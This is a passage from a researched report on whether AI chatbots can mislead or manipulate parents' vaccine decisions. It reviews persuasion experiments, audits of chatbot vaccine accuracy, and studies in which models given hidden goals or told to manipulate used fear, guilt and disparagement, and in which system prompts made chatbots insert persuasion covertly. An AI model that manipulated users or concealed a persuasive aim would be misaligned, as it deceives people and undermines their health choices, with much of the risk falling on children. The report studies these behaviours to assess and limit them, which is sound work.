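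The rating scale could account for some of the difference, because it ends at 100. A person who started at 55, the average, could fall 40 points to 15, but would have to reach 95 to rise by 40. Anyone who started above 60 could not rise by 40 points. The researchers looked at the size of changes only after seeing the data, which is another reason to wait for a replication before relying on this result.

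Corrections more than reversed the increase in belief. After hearing arguments for a theory, people read that the AI might have misled them, answered questions to check their understanding, and then talked with a model that went through the false claims. In the first experiment, their belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. With standard GPT-4o, it fell by 15.4 points, to 3.2 points below where it had started.

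Few people outside an experiment would get a correction like this, which came within minutes from a model that had the whole earlier conversation, including the misleading model's instructions. A father who has heard from a chatbot that a vaccine is dangerous may never learn who wrote the chatbot's system prompt. His doctor, who hasn't seen the conversation, would have to guess which claims to answer. By the time they gave their final rating, participants also knew what the researchers wanted them to believe.

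The correction also makes it impossible to know how long the false beliefs would have lasted. Even the lasting effect of true arguments is uncertain. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026), a model argued against conspiracy theories about the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. One to two months later, people who had heard the arguments about Trump were less likely than other participants to suspect a cover-up of a second attempt on his life. People who had heard the arguments about Kirk were no less suspicious than other participants about a later shooting, though they scored slightly lower on conspiracy beliefs in general.

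True claims had their clearest advantage over false ones in what people would tell others. When Costello, Pelrine and colleagues asked participants to write mock social media posts, conversations against a theory greatly improved the posts, while conversations for a theory had little effect on them. People may want to be surer of a claim before repeating it in public than before raising their private rating of it. This is reassuring about the spread of false theories, but less so about parents' decisions, because a parent can leave a consent form unsigned without telling anyone why.

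### Questions with a right answer

Quiz experiments seem to show that models persuade people much more easily of true claims than false ones. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), participants earned money for correct answers to ten two-choice questions on general knowledge, illusions and future events. On each question, a persuader tried to steer them towards either the right answer or the wrong one. Participants went along with Claude 3.5 Sonnet 88.6% of the time when it argued for the right answer and 45.7% when it argued for the wrong one.

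Those percentages include people who would have given the same answer anyway. If 70% of people would get a question right on their own, Claude's honest arguments would have raised the share of right answers by about 19 points, and its misleading ones would have raised the share of wrong answers by about 16. The gap between 88.6% and 45.7% would then mostly reflect what people already knew. Liu and colleagues did find that Claude made people more accurate when it argued for the right answer and less accurate when it argued for the wrong one.

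Human persuaders, who earned money for each success, succeeded 85.1% of the time when arguing for right answers and 35.4% of the time when arguing for wrong ones. Claude's lead over them was therefore about three times as large for wrong answers as for right ones. The humans may have been worse at sounding sure of something false, since the researchers' analysis of the messages suggests that Claude expressed more conviction. The difference could also be because 85% left little room for improvement.

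Whether true claims persuade people more easily than false ones seems to depend on how confident people already are. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments in which people answered questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of the questions with an adviser for up to five minutes each. Arguments for the right answer worked better than arguments for the wrong one only when people had been very confident in their own answer. Less confident people were about as easy to persuade in either direction. This fits the results on conspiracy theories, where all the participants were undecided, and suggests that those results might not hold for people with firm views.

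People also failed to notice that a model was always wrong unless they saw the correct answers. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they followed a model 67% of the time if it had always been right and 21% of the time if it had always been wrong. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and Jones and colleagues conclude that a good record made no difference.

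Parents rarely get such feedback about vaccines. A mother who turns down the HPV vaccine on a chatbot's advice won't learn even within a few years whether the advice was bad. If she accepts the vaccine and her daughter faints, she sees that at once, but she will never see the infection the vaccine prevented. Her own experience could therefore make a misleading chatbot look more reliable than an honest one.

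### From conspiracy theories to a child's vaccine

The participants in the conspiracy experiments resemble only some of the parents who hesitate over vaccines. In the HPV trial by Sehgal and colleagues, parents' starting intentions to vaccinate were low on average but had a standard deviation of 34 points, so many must have been close to zero and some well above the middle. Some parents who answered zero may have thought their child was too young. But the trial clearly included many parents who were further from undecided than anyone in the conspiracy experiments.

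A misleading chatbot could probably most influence parents who are unsure whether vaccines are safe. Parents who are sure they are safe may be harder to mislead, if the finding by Jones and colleagues extends from physics questions to health.

Most of the theories were about politics and history. The earlier version of the paper by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues groups them by subject, including the Kennedy assassination, the September 11 attacks, election fraud, COVID-19 and the drug industry. Models both raised and lowered belief across the subjects, though by different amounts. Some people therefore heard a model argue for a medical conspiracy theory. But the paper has no separate result for vaccines, and believing that a company hid something is very different from refusing an injection for a child.

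Medical topics differ from these theories in ways that could favour either true or false claims. Doctors and health agencies have published detailed answers to the common worries about vaccines, and a parent can ask a nurse about anything that sounds wrong. A new rumour is harder to rebut because there is less to cite against it. In the experiments on the attacks on Trump and Kirk, conversations held within days lowered belief by about 7 points more than an unrelated chat did, a smaller effect than models have usually achieved with older theories. Hardly anything was known about the man who shot at Trump, and the model relied less on facts and more on advice to wait for better information. A model arguing for a false claim can invent evidence even when little is known. If a child died shortly after a vaccination, a false explanation might spread before anyone had the facts to answer it.

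The participants also had nothing at stake, because they didn't have to act on their ratings. Parents might check a chatbot's claims much more carefully when their child's health depends on them, or a single alarming claim might frighten them more.

Acting on a false belief can also be easier than acting on a true one. A parent whom a chatbot has persuaded to vaccinate still has to arrange the vaccination and perhaps pay for it, while a parent who has become more doubtful only has to do nothing. A shift toward doubt could therefore prevent more vaccinations than an equal shift toward confidence, measured on the same belief scale, would add. This is an inference from how vaccination works, and no trial has measured it.

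Most research on misinformation written by people points to small effects, which gives some idea of the likely effect of false claims from models. A consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, concludes that misinformation has a small average effect on intentions. In one trial it describes, five false social media posts about COVID-19 vaccines slightly reduced the number of people in the UK and the US who said they would "definitely" get vaccinated. In three experiments, de Saint Laurent, Murphy and colleagues (2022) found no significant effect of a single piece of vaccine information (*Measuring the effects of misinformation exposure and beliefs on behavioural intentions*).

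A conversation could well be more persuasive than a post. In the experiments by de Saint Laurent and colleagues, true information had no significant effect either, yet in the HPV trial, three minutes with a chatbot or an official web page raised parents' intentions by 8 to 13 points. If longer and more relevant information can have that much effect, the failure of one false post is weak evidence of what a misleading conversation would do.

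### The experiment nobody has run

Several studies come close to testing a model that argues against vaccination, but each has an important gap. Spitale and colleagues showed tweets to 697 people, who more often judged false tweets to be true when GPT-3 had written them than when a person had. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review that describes this study, cautions that the result doesn't show that AI is generally more persuasive on health topics. In *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale*, researchers had a model reword false posts from a real COVID-19 disinformation campaign. They asked people whether the posts seemed true and whether they would share them, but not whether they would get vaccinated.

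In *Parental Perceptions of Dynamic Exchanges of Human Papillomavirus Vaccine Misinformation and Corrections*, Tang, Burston and colleagues showed false claims about the HPV vaccine to some of the 1,576 parents in their study, but the AI corrected these claims instead of making them. The evidence in *Generative AI and health misinformation* that a model's errors can affect decisions comes from tourism. ChatGPT gave people incorrect travel information, and their opinions of the destinations and their travel plans shifted to match.

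The first ethical difficulty with a vaccination trial that involves deception is that the person who could fall ill is a child, who has not agreed to take part and would gain nothing from it. Adults can consent to a study that involves deception. Jones and colleagues, for example, told participants on the consent form that some deception was necessary and that they would get a full explanation at the end.

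Correcting false beliefs quickly reduces the risk, but it also prevents researchers from measuring the most important outcome, whether a misleading chatbot leads to fewer vaccinations. To measure that, they would have to leave parents with false beliefs for weeks while the parents made their decisions, and they would then be unable to reach some of them. In the trial by Sehgal and colleagues, 404 of the 1,297 parents (31%) gave no rating after 45 days. The same losses in a trial with a misleading chatbot could leave almost a third of the parents without a correction.

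A correction may not work for everyone who receives it. In the conspiracy experiments, average belief ended below its starting point, but some people may have remained convinced. A few such people can do little harm if the theory is about chemicals in the sky, but parents who still half believe that a vaccine is dangerous might leave their children unprotected.

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by asking about an imaginary decision. The American Psychological Association's statement describes an experiment in which people who read an anti-vaccine conspiracy theory were less likely than those who hadn't to say they would immunise a fictitious child against a new disease. A person wrote that text, but a similar study could have a model argue the same case in conversation, followed immediately by a correction. It would show how far a chatbot can lower people's intention to vaccinate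 a fictitious child for a few minutes, but not how many real vaccinations a misleading chatbot would prevent.

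## Can models manipulate people's health choices?

In a large study by Google DeepMind, a model told to use manipulative techniques changed more people's preferences between two health supplements than a set of written reviews did. It did not clearly make people more willing to pay for their choice, and a model given a hidden goal but not told to manipulate had no more effect than the reviews. A field experiment found that covert persuasion in everyday chatbot use had very little effect, but its subject was economic policy, not health.

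### Choosing between two supplements

Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies of Google's Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the US, the UK and India, covering public policy, finance and health. The 3,189 people in the health studies believed they were testing an AI health platform. Each chose sleep, digestion or inflammation and read about two supplements that the researchers had made up.

Neither sleep supplement was clearly better. One tablet worked within 15 to 20 minutes for 90% of users but left 30% groggy for two or three hours the next morning. The other took 60 to 90 minutes and might work less well during stress, but had few side effects. Participants marked their preference on a scale from 0 to 100, with one supplement at each end.

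The researchers then randomly divided the participants into three groups. The first talked with a model that had the hidden goal of promoting one of the supplements. The second talked with a model that had the same hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative techniques. The third read information cards presented as focus group reviews, three praising one supplement and three criticising the other. Because the cards were also one-sided, the study compares the models' influence with that of one-sided text, not with the effect of seeing no message.

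Afterwards, participants marked their preference again. They could give up between 20% and 100% of their bonus for a three- to seven-day trial of the supplement they had chosen. They could also ask to consult a health adviser about it. The supplements didn't exist, but participants had reason to think they were spending real money.

Akbulut and colleagues counted changes of preference in two ways, depending on where a person started. Someone who leaned away from the promoted supplement "flipped" if their new rating reached or crossed the midpoint of the scale. Someone who started at the midpoint or already leaned towards the promoted supplement "strengthened" their preference if they moved at least half of the remaining distance to that end of the scale. For example, a person who started at 40 and heard arguments for the supplement at 0 had to reach 20 or below. These counts don't show how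 far people moved. If the promoted supplement was at 100, a move from 49 to 51 counted as a flip, but a move from 5 to 45 didn't.

The table gives the share of people with each outcome in the health studies. The odds ratios, shown with 95% confidence intervals, compare each model with the cards.

| Outcome | Cards | Model with hidden goal only | Model told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference flipped | 46.3% | 40.7%; 0.79 (0.62 to 1.02) | 55.1%; 1.42 (1.11 to 1.82) |
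| Preference strengthened | 57.7% | 50.0%; 0.73 (0.58 to 0.93) | 58.7%; 1.04 (0.82 to 1.32) |
| Asked to consult an adviser | 20.4% | 21.1%; 1.05 (0.85 to 1.29) | 21.4%; 1.07 (0.87 to 1.32) |
| Gave up bonus money | 9.7% | 9.9%; 1.02 (0.77 to 1.36) | 11.0%; 1.16 (0.87 to 1.53) |

The model told to manipulate reversed the preferences of about 9 more people in every 100 than the cards did, and about 14 more than the model with only a hidden goal. The model with only a hidden goal strengthened preferences less often than the cards did.

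Behaviour did not differ significantly between groups. About one person in ten gave up some bonus money, whatever they had read. A modest effect is still possible, since the interval for the model told to manipulate runs from 13% lower odds of giving up money to 53% higher odds.

Participants' ratings suggest why the model with only a hidden goal did badly. They rated its knowledge of health 2.8 out of 5, compared with 4.1 for knowledge in the finance studies and 4.3 in the policy studies, and found it more repetitive. Akbulut and colleagues suspect that built-in safeguards on health kept the model close to the information in its system prompt and made the conversation dull.

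The model told to manipulate scored somewhat higher, at 3.3 for knowledge. It may have flipped more preferences partly because it was better to talk to, not only because it frightened people or made them feel guilty. The researchers didn't count manipulative techniques in the health conversations, so they can't separate these explanations.

### Was health really the hardest subject?

In the finance studies, people divided a hypothetical sum between a stable fund and a risky one, then decided whether to invest a real bonus the same way. In the policy studies, they gave their view of a proposal such as a national minimum wage, then could sign a petition or donate to a campaign group, which the researchers had also invented. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), Google DeepMind's summary of the research, reports that the model was least effective on health.

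That is true compared with the cards. For the model told to manipulate, the odds ratio for flipping was 3.44 in finance and 2.10 in policy, but only 1.42 in health. The shares of people who flipped give a different impression.

| Subject | Cards | Model with hidden goal only | Model told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |

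The model told to manipulate flipped a larger share of people in health than in policy, but its advantage over the cards was smaller in health because the health cards were unusually persuasive. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that reviews by ordinary users may have appealed to people more than the analysts' opinions and search summaries on the other cards. The shares also aren't directly comparable between subjects, since people probably give up a preference for an unfamiliar supplement more easily than a political opinion. These results don't show that people are generally hard to manipulate about their health.

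Behaviour changed most clearly in finance, where 62% of people invested bonus money after talking with the model told to manipulate them, compared with 52% of those who read cards. In policy, both models led more people to sign a petition, but neither significantly increased donations.

In the health studies, people in India differed from those in the US and the UK on all four measures. They were more likely to give up bonus money or ask for an adviser, but less likely to strengthen their preference. The US and the UK differed from each other only in how many people gave up bonus money. The researchers combined the groups for this comparison, including people who had only read cards, so the figures don't show that the model influenced people in India more. Participants there may have been readier to try a supplement whatever they had read.

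Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) found that the model was not significantly more effective at manipulating people than the company's earlier models.

### More manipulation did not reliably mean more success

Akbulut and colleagues measured propensity by counting eight techniques:

- appeals to fear
- appeals to guilt
- disparaging or blaming another group
- making people doubt the information around them
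- making people doubt their own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

The researchers reported results only for the policy conversations, because they had tested their AI judge on that subject. The model told to manipulate used at least one manipulative technique in 30.3% of its replies, and the model given only a hidden goal did so in 8.8%. Fear, disparagement and guilt were the most common techniques.

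A hidden goal therefore seems to be enough to produce some manipulation. The researchers also ran conversations in which another model played the participant. In these, the techniques appeared in 64.5% of replies when the model was instructed to manipulate, 22.3% when it had a hidden goal, and 1.9% when its task was simply to help the person decide. All the rates that can be compared were higher than with real people, probably because simulated participants behave differently in conversation.

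The exact percentages should be treated with caution because people disagree about what counts as a manipulative technique. The AI judge was right on about 95% of clear examples labelled by experts, but it matched human judgements on only 57% of a harder set of replies. Experts agreed with the judge only slightly more often than chance, and with lay raters no more often than chance. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) found similar disagreement. Two of the researchers labelled 100 replies and agreed only moderately with each other, while an AI classifier hardly agreed with either. The judge's figures are more useful for comparing two sets of instructions than for estimating how often a model manipulates.

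In the policy studies, telling the model to manipulate people more than tripled the share of its replies that contained a manipulative technique. But the share of people who reversed their position was only about 3 percentage points higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People were less likely to end up agreeing with the model in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to in those where it disparaged a group or raised doubts about other sources of information.

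These are correlations, and the researchers didn't correct for having tested many of them. A model might use guilt only after someone has resisted its other arguments. Conversations where the model used guilt would then end in less agreement, even if the guilt had been slightly persuasive.

Other experiments also found that adding manipulative techniques made little difference. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), people discussed emotional problems with an AI agent. They shifted towards a harmful option in 12.8% of cases with a neutral agent, 42.3% with an agent pursuing a hidden aim, and 41.5% when an agent with that aim was also given explicit psychological strategies. This suggests that a hidden aim can cause much of the harm. However, the agent without listed strategies may have used some anyway, so the result doesn't show that such techniques are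 ineffective.

*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem et al., 2026) studied 1,035 people who asked a model for everyday advice. Some asked whether mental health apps help, and in one version the model had a hidden commercial aim to make paid tools seem better than free ones. The researchers scored the conversations with four existing methods for detecting manipulation or rating persuasion, and none of the scores tracked how much people's beliefs changed.

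One explanation is that most of the persuasion comes from facts and reasons, as in *Just the Facts*, so a few appeals to guilt may add little to a dozen specific claims. Clumsy techniques could also put people off. Finally, counting techniques gives a mild remark about other people's choices the same weight as a frightening lie, although their effects may be very different.

In the health results, the model instructed to manipulate reversed clearly more preferences than the model without those instructions, so we can't simply conclude that manipulation doesn't work. Measuring both how often a model manipulates and how often it changes minds would let a developer detect harm from a few effective replies, as well as manipulation that fails to persuade people but still damages their ability to deliberate.

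### Covert persuasion over eight weeks

In these studies, the whole conversation was about the subject of the persuasion attempt. A company that wanted to influence its users without their noticing would have to wait for a suitable moment to bring up its subject. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested this approach with 3,160 American voters on a chatbot platform the researchers built. The topic was universal basic income, a regular, unconditional cash payment to everyone.

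Participants used the platform for four weeks before the experiment to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, 1,422 of them used a version that argued against their existing view of basic income. Its system prompt instructed it to add one or two sentences on the subject when a conversation had already turned to something related, such as jobs or taxes, and at most once per conversation. The others used an ordinary version. At the end, 632 of those who had used the ordinary version were assigned to a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

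The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (the unit of Cohen's *d*), while the one open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a proposal to pay every adult $1,500 a month, these effects correspond to changes in support of 1 percentage point for the covert persuasion (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7) and 21 points for the open conversation (16.9 to 24.9).

Many people never encountered the arguments. After five weeks, the chatbot had mentioned basic income to only a third of the covert group. Velez and colleagues then added suggested conversation topics and an economic news story to the platform, which raised the share to 60% by the end, but the chatbot still mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations.

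Lack of exposure doesn't explain the whole difference. Among people who received the arguments, the estimated effect was 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. People whose earlier chats had offered the most openings for the arguments received more than twice as many as those whose chats had offered the fewest, but were no more persuaded. A passing mention may be too short to persuade. The sentences about basic income totalled a median of 54 words in a covert conversation, while the chatbot wrote 212 words in the open one.

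The timing of the surveys favoured the open conversation, because participants gave their opinions immediately after it, while the covert arguments could have been weeks old when participants were surveyed. Among people who had an opening for the subject in the last 24 hours, the effect of the covert version was 0.099, closer to that of the open conversation but still much smaller. Velez and colleagues had planned a follow-up survey four weeks later but dropped it because the covert effect was so small, so the experiment doesn't show how long the larger effect lasted.

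Some participants noticed the covert persuasion. Those who used the persuasive version rated the chatbot as more biased and more intent on persuading them than users of the ordinary version did, by about 0.1 points on a five-point scale. They were also a little less willing to keep using it, but they did not use it less during the eight weeks and trusted it about as much. Participants knew they were in a study and might encounter persuasive information, which could have made them more alert than people using a chatbot outside a study.

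A chatbot that raised doubts about vaccines in chats about holidays or homework would probably have just as few opportunities to persuade. But a mother who asks whether to sign her daughter's vaccination consent form has raised the subject herself and wants a full answer. If the chatbot's deployer secretly wanted to influence her decision, the conversation would resemble open persuasion in length and focus, but she wouldn't know that the chatbot was set up to persuade her. The small effect over eight weeks is therefore little reassurance about conversations in which parents ask for advice. No one appears to have tested covert persuasion about vaccination in such conversations.

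### Is a chatbot that promotes vaccination manipulative?

Rational persuasion and manipulation can be hard to tell apart when a chatbot promotes vaccination. The chatbot may frighten a parent into a good decision, or use only facts without telling her that it is trying to persuade her.

Information can frighten people without manipulating them. Akbulut and colleagues define an appeal to fear as exaggerating real dangers or inventing new ones. A mother deciding whether to vaccinate her daughter against HPV needs to know that the virus causes almost all cervical cancer, even if it alarms her. Telling her that an unvaccinated girl will probably get cancer exaggerates the danger and would be manipulative, even if it led her to accept a vaccine that benefits her daughter.

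The case for evidence-based persuasion is that it treats parents as people who can weigh reasons. A chatbot that gives a mother accurate, relevant facts is using rational persuasion, even if its deployer hopes she will say yes. Withholding those facts would not make her decision more independent, since what she had read on social media could still influence it. Adults may be entitled to take risks with their own health, but here much of the risk falls on a child, which gives a health service a stronger reason to try to persuade her.

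The objection is that the parent doesn't know what the reply is meant to achieve. Shen and colleagues describe manipulation as covertly pursuing an aim that the user has not agreed to and has no reason to suspect, whereas persuasion openly argues for a position. A mother who asks whether a vaccine is safe will probably assume the reply is meant to answer her question. If the system prompt tells the model to get her consent, the facts in the reply are also chosen for that purpose. Had she known this, she might have asked what was left out or checked with her doctor. Without that knowledge, she can examine each fact in the reply but not how the facts were chosen.

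When a chatbot carries a health department's name, its aim is hardly a secret, because parents expect a health department to recommend the vaccines on its schedule, just as they expect a doctor to. This reasoning doesn't apply to a general-purpose assistant, or to a chatbot that presents itself as neutral while following instructions to persuade. Under the definition by El-Sayed and colleagues, a chatbot that falsely presents itself as neutral may also be manipulative, because it misrepresents what the parent is reading.

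Chatbots and parents usually share the goal of a healthy child, but a parent can have that goal without wanting a vaccination. Some parents in the trial by Sehgal and colleagues wanted to let their child decide when older. A chatbot designed only to obtain consent could treat that preference as an obstacle, while one designed to support a good decision would explain the risks of waiting and accept the parent's answer. Shen and colleagues warn that steering people away from a considered personal choice can be paternalistic towards the individual even when it benefits the public. They add that steering is harder to justify when the person is vulnerable, the action cannot be undone or one side has much more power. All three conditions may apply when a frightened parent talks to a well-informed chatbot about an injection.

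The strongest argument for concealing a chatbot's aim from parents is that disclosing it could harm children. If disclosure made some parents stop listening, a few children might go unvaccinated and later develop a cancer that the vaccine could have prevented. Those children's interests seem to outweigh a parent's interest in knowing the reason for the chatbot's wording.

But the evidence gives little reason to expect such a trade-off. In *Just the Facts*, telling people that a model would try to change their minds did not detectably make it less persuasive. Smith and colleagues did find a large effect, but their 488 participants sought advice from a model with a hidden and harmful aim. Those who saw an explanation of its techniques and aim during the conversation moved 78% less towards that aim than those who did not. Because the explanation covered both, the experiment can't show which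 mattered more. If disclosing the aim of an honest vaccine chatbot did make many parents change their minds, that would suggest they had been relying on a false impression of neutrality.

Concern for the child can also justify open measures much more forceful than a chatbot. A government that thinks a vaccine is important enough can require it for school entry. Parents can argue against that rule, vote against it or challenge it in court, but they cannot contest an instruction in a system prompt that they never see. If they discovered such an instruction, they could also come to distrust accurate advice about other vaccines.

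A chatbot that discloses its aim could still push too hard. The Communication Initiative's summary of research on vaccine chatbots mentions one with a protocol for continuing to recommend HPV vaccination when a parent resisted or disengaged. If a father says he is worried about fainting, explaining how nurses prevent injuries from falls addresses his concern. If he says he has decided against the vaccine, one offer of further information still leaves him free to refuse. But raising a new argument every time he says no would start to work by tiring him out rather than by giving him reasons, even if every argument were sound.

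A health department could avoid much of this problem by instructing its chatbot to inform parents rather than persuade them. In *Just the Facts*, a model told only to inform changed beliefs about as much as one told to persuade. No trial has tested whether this holds for vaccines. If it does, the department would lose little persuasive effect by telling its chatbot only to inform, and parents would have less reason to suspect the answers.

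## What do chatbots tell parents who ask about health?

Chatbots usually answer questions about vaccines correctly. In the few audits that asked them a hesitant user's questions, they did not encourage the user's doubts. Their mistakes are more often about who needs a vaccine, when they need it and how many doses they need. People who regularly ask AI about health are more likely than others to believe false claims about vaccines, but this doesn't show that chatbots misled them.

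In most of the experiments in the earlier sections, researchers told a model what to argue for. A parent who opens ChatGPT at home usually gets a model that nobody has instructed to promote or oppose vaccination.

### How many parents ask

KFF (2026), a US health policy research organisation, polled 1,343 adults in February and March 2026. In the past year, 32% had used AI for information or advice about their physical or mental health. More had asked a health professional (80%) or used a search engine (68%), although many search engines now include AI summaries in their results. In May, KFF found that 29% of adults used AI for health at least once a month, up from 17% in June 2024. Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* gives a similar figure for June 2026, with 34% of adults using chatbots for at least one of eight health-related reasons.

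KFF did not report how many parents use AI for health. In a Harris poll for the medical reference publisher Merck Manuals, *More than 3 in 5 Americans use AI tools for medical information* (2026), 83% of parents with children under 18 said they did, compared with 52% of other adults. Both figures are probably too high. The poll found that over 60% of all adults use AI for medical information, nearly twice KFF's figure from almost the same week. Harris polled people only online, where they may be keener on AI, whereas KFF sampled people at random and reached some by telephone. Parents probably use AI more than other adults, partly because they are younger. Pew found that at least 40% of adults under 50 use chatbots for health, compared with 17% of those aged 65 or over.

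*AI and Parenting*, an April 2026 survey of 1,004 US parents by the hospital Lurie Children's, suggests what parents do with the answers. Health or medical information was their most common use of AI for parenting, ahead of meal planning and advice on behaviour. The survey found that 31% had followed AI advice over their own instincts, and 30% of those had done so on a health matter, or about 9% of all the parents. Half always double-checked the advice and 9% never did. The hospital doesn't explain how it recruited the parents, so these figures are only a rough guide.

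Estimates of trust in AI health advice depend on how the question is asked. KFF found that 69% of people who had used AI for physical health trusted it at least a fair amount to provide reliable health information, compared with 18% of those who had not. In a Gallup poll that PBS reported, about a third of recent users trusted the accuracy of AI health advice, about a third distrusted it and about a third did neither. Gallup's neutral option may explain much of the difference between the two polls.

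In KFF's first poll, 58% of people who had asked AI about their physical health later checked with a doctor. But 18% of AI health users said a major reason they used it was that they lacked a regular provider or an appointment, and among those under 30 the figure was 38%. Young parents without a doctor may have nobody to correct a wrong answer.

### Do chatbots make people believe vaccine myths?

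In its May poll, KFF asked 2,480 adults about four false claims, including that the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine has been proven to cause autism. Among adults who asked AI for health advice at least weekly, 35% thought this was probably or definitely true, compared with 20% of those who never asked. Weekly users were also more likely to believe that mRNA vaccines can change a person's DNA. The link between AI use and belief in false claims remained after KFF allowed for differences in age, race and ethnicity, education and political party.

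Chatbots could have caused some of this difference by giving people false information. But KFF questioned people only once, so the poll can't show whether they believed the myth before they used a chatbot. A father who suspects that the MMR vaccine causes autism has more reason to ask a chatbot about it than a father who has never worried. If the chatbot told him there was no link and he didn't believe the answer, he would still count as an AI user who believed the myth.

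Lacking a trusted doctor could also lead people both to use chatbots and to believe myths. Among adults without a health care provider they trusted, 46% thought that COVID-19 vaccines had killed more people than the virus, compared with 24% of other adults. KFF does not list having a trusted provider or using social media among the factors it controlled for when it compared AI users with non-users. Of people who used social media for health weekly, 37% believed the autism claim, compared with 16% of those who never did. Some people use both chatbots and social media, so what they read on social media could account for part of the difference between AI users and non-users.

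Belief in the autism myth has not changed notably in KFF's polls, although use of AI for health has nearly doubled in two years. This is only weak evidence that chatbots do not increase belief in the myth. Even if chatbots caused the whole 15-percentage-point difference between users and non-users, the 12-point rise in monthly use would have raised the national figure by only about 2 points (12% of 15), which is too small for these polls to detect reliably.

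The little direct evidence available suggests that chatbots correct misconceptions. In the study by Lu and colleagues, students had fewer misconceptions after discussing the influenza vaccine with ChatGPT, but there was no control group. To find out what happens in ordinary use, researchers would have to follow people over time or randomly encourage some of them to ask a chatbot their health questions.

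Chatbots' answers matter because many parents are unsure what to believe. Fewer than one in ten adults were certain that any of KFF's four myths was true. Of the parents who had skipped or delayed a recommended childhood vaccine, 57% thought the autism claim was probably or definitely true, compared with 30% of parents who had kept up to date. But 45% of those who had skipped or delayed gave a mix of "true" and "false" answers across the four claims, mostly qualified with "probably". In the conspiracy experiments by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, the people a model could move in either direction were those without firm views.

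### How accurate are the answers?

*Assessment of vaccine information accuracy across large language models* (Siebielec and Raciborski, 2026) reports how four chatbots answered 90 multiple-choice questions in Polish in March 2026. The questions came from a vaccine information site run by Polish public health bodies. Google's Gemini answered 98% correctly, DeepSeek 97%, Microsoft's Copilot 92% and ChatGPT 86%. The researchers used the free versions that don't require an account, as many parents would, so paying users may get better answers.

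The chatbots made 25 errors in 360 answers. Ten were about COVID-19 vaccines for children or about which vaccines are mandatory or recommended in Poland. All four chatbots failed to pick the correct description of the chickenpox vaccine. ChatGPT and Copilot had trouble with a question about recent changes to the Polish vaccination schedule, but the questions dated from May 2025. If the schedule had changed again by March 2026, an up-to-date answer could have been marked wrong.

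Siebielec and Raciborski also asked each chatbot where to find vaccine information and about the advantages and disadvantages of universal vaccination. They judged the answers correct but too vague to be useful on their own. They had expected statistics, reasons and links to specific pages, but had told the chatbots to keep each answer under 200 words. A parent who set no limit might have received more detail, and could ask for it.

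Chen, Wass and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models on multilingual vaccine knowledge*, used a much larger set of 1,886 multiple-choice questions about 14 vaccines, asked in English, Spanish and Chinese. They tested seven models in October 2024 and six newer ones in July 2025. Average accuracy was 86.0% in English, 83.7% in Spanish and 80.0% in Chinese. The newer models had 57% higher odds of answering correctly than the older ones, so current models would probably do better.

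The differences between languages may come mostly from the questions, because the researchers compiled each language's set separately. When they gave two of the models the same 100 questions in all three languages, accuracy was similar. The few answers that changed between languages were mainly about safety and dosing.

Accuracy also varied by vaccine. It was 90.5% for influenza and 88.4% for HPV, but 77.7% for pneumococcal vaccines, which many countries give to babies, and 76.4% for dengue. Chen and colleagues suggest that models were trained on more text about the widely discussed vaccines. The table shows accuracy for the main types of question.

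| Type of question | Share of all questions | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting misconceptions | 7% | 93.0% |
| Effectiveness and benefits | 15% | 86.3% |
| Safety and side effects | 13% | 85.0% |
| Cost and access | 4% | 82.6% |
| Dosing and recommendations | 42% | 82.5% |
| Vaccine types and basic facts | 11% | 82.5% |

Models were best at rebutting myths. A parent who asks whether the MMR vaccine causes autism is therefore more likely to get a correct answer than one who asks when the second dose is due.

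### Why a high score can hide risky mistakes

Chen and colleagues examined 150 of the wrong answers. In about half of them, the model gave a general statement that ignored a rule specific to the vaccine. About a third involved the wrong interval between doses, the wrong age group or a missed contraindication (a reason not to give someone a particular vaccine). One model recommended two doses for people aged 15 or over, who needed three. Another overlooked pregnancy as a reason to avoid a live vaccine.

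An accuracy score counts all errors equally, although some are much more harmful than others. If a chatbot gets the history of a vaccine wrong, the child is not harmed. But if it tells a mother that her daughter needs two doses instead of three, she may stop after the second and believe that her daughter is fully protected. The wrong answer would probably read as smoothly as a right one, and it might match what she had heard from a friend with a younger daughter.

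The chance of getting a wrong answer also grows with each question. The median parent in the trial by Hou and colleagues asked a chatbot 12 questions. If a chatbot is right 98% of the time and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one mistake in 12 answers is about 22%. At 86% accuracy, the chance is about 84%. These figures are illustrative, because parents' questions may be easier or harder than those in a test.

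People may also fail to notice the mistakes, as participants did in the experiments by Jones and colleagues. In a KFF poll, 69% of people who used AI for health at least monthly were confident that they could tell true health information from false in its answers, compared with 51% of those who used it less often or never, but the poll did not test whether either group could.

A multiple-choice test can make a chatbot look better than it would be with a parent, because the correct answer is among the options and the model only has to pick it. The test can also make the chatbot look worse, because the model can't ask how old the child is or tell the parent to check with a nurse, which would both be sensible replies to a question about doses.

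Chen and colleagues recommend connecting vaccine chatbots to the official schedule of the user's country, using fixed rules for doses and ages, and passing difficult personal cases to a human. A parent who uses a general chatbot can get some of the same protection by checking any dose advice against the official schedule.

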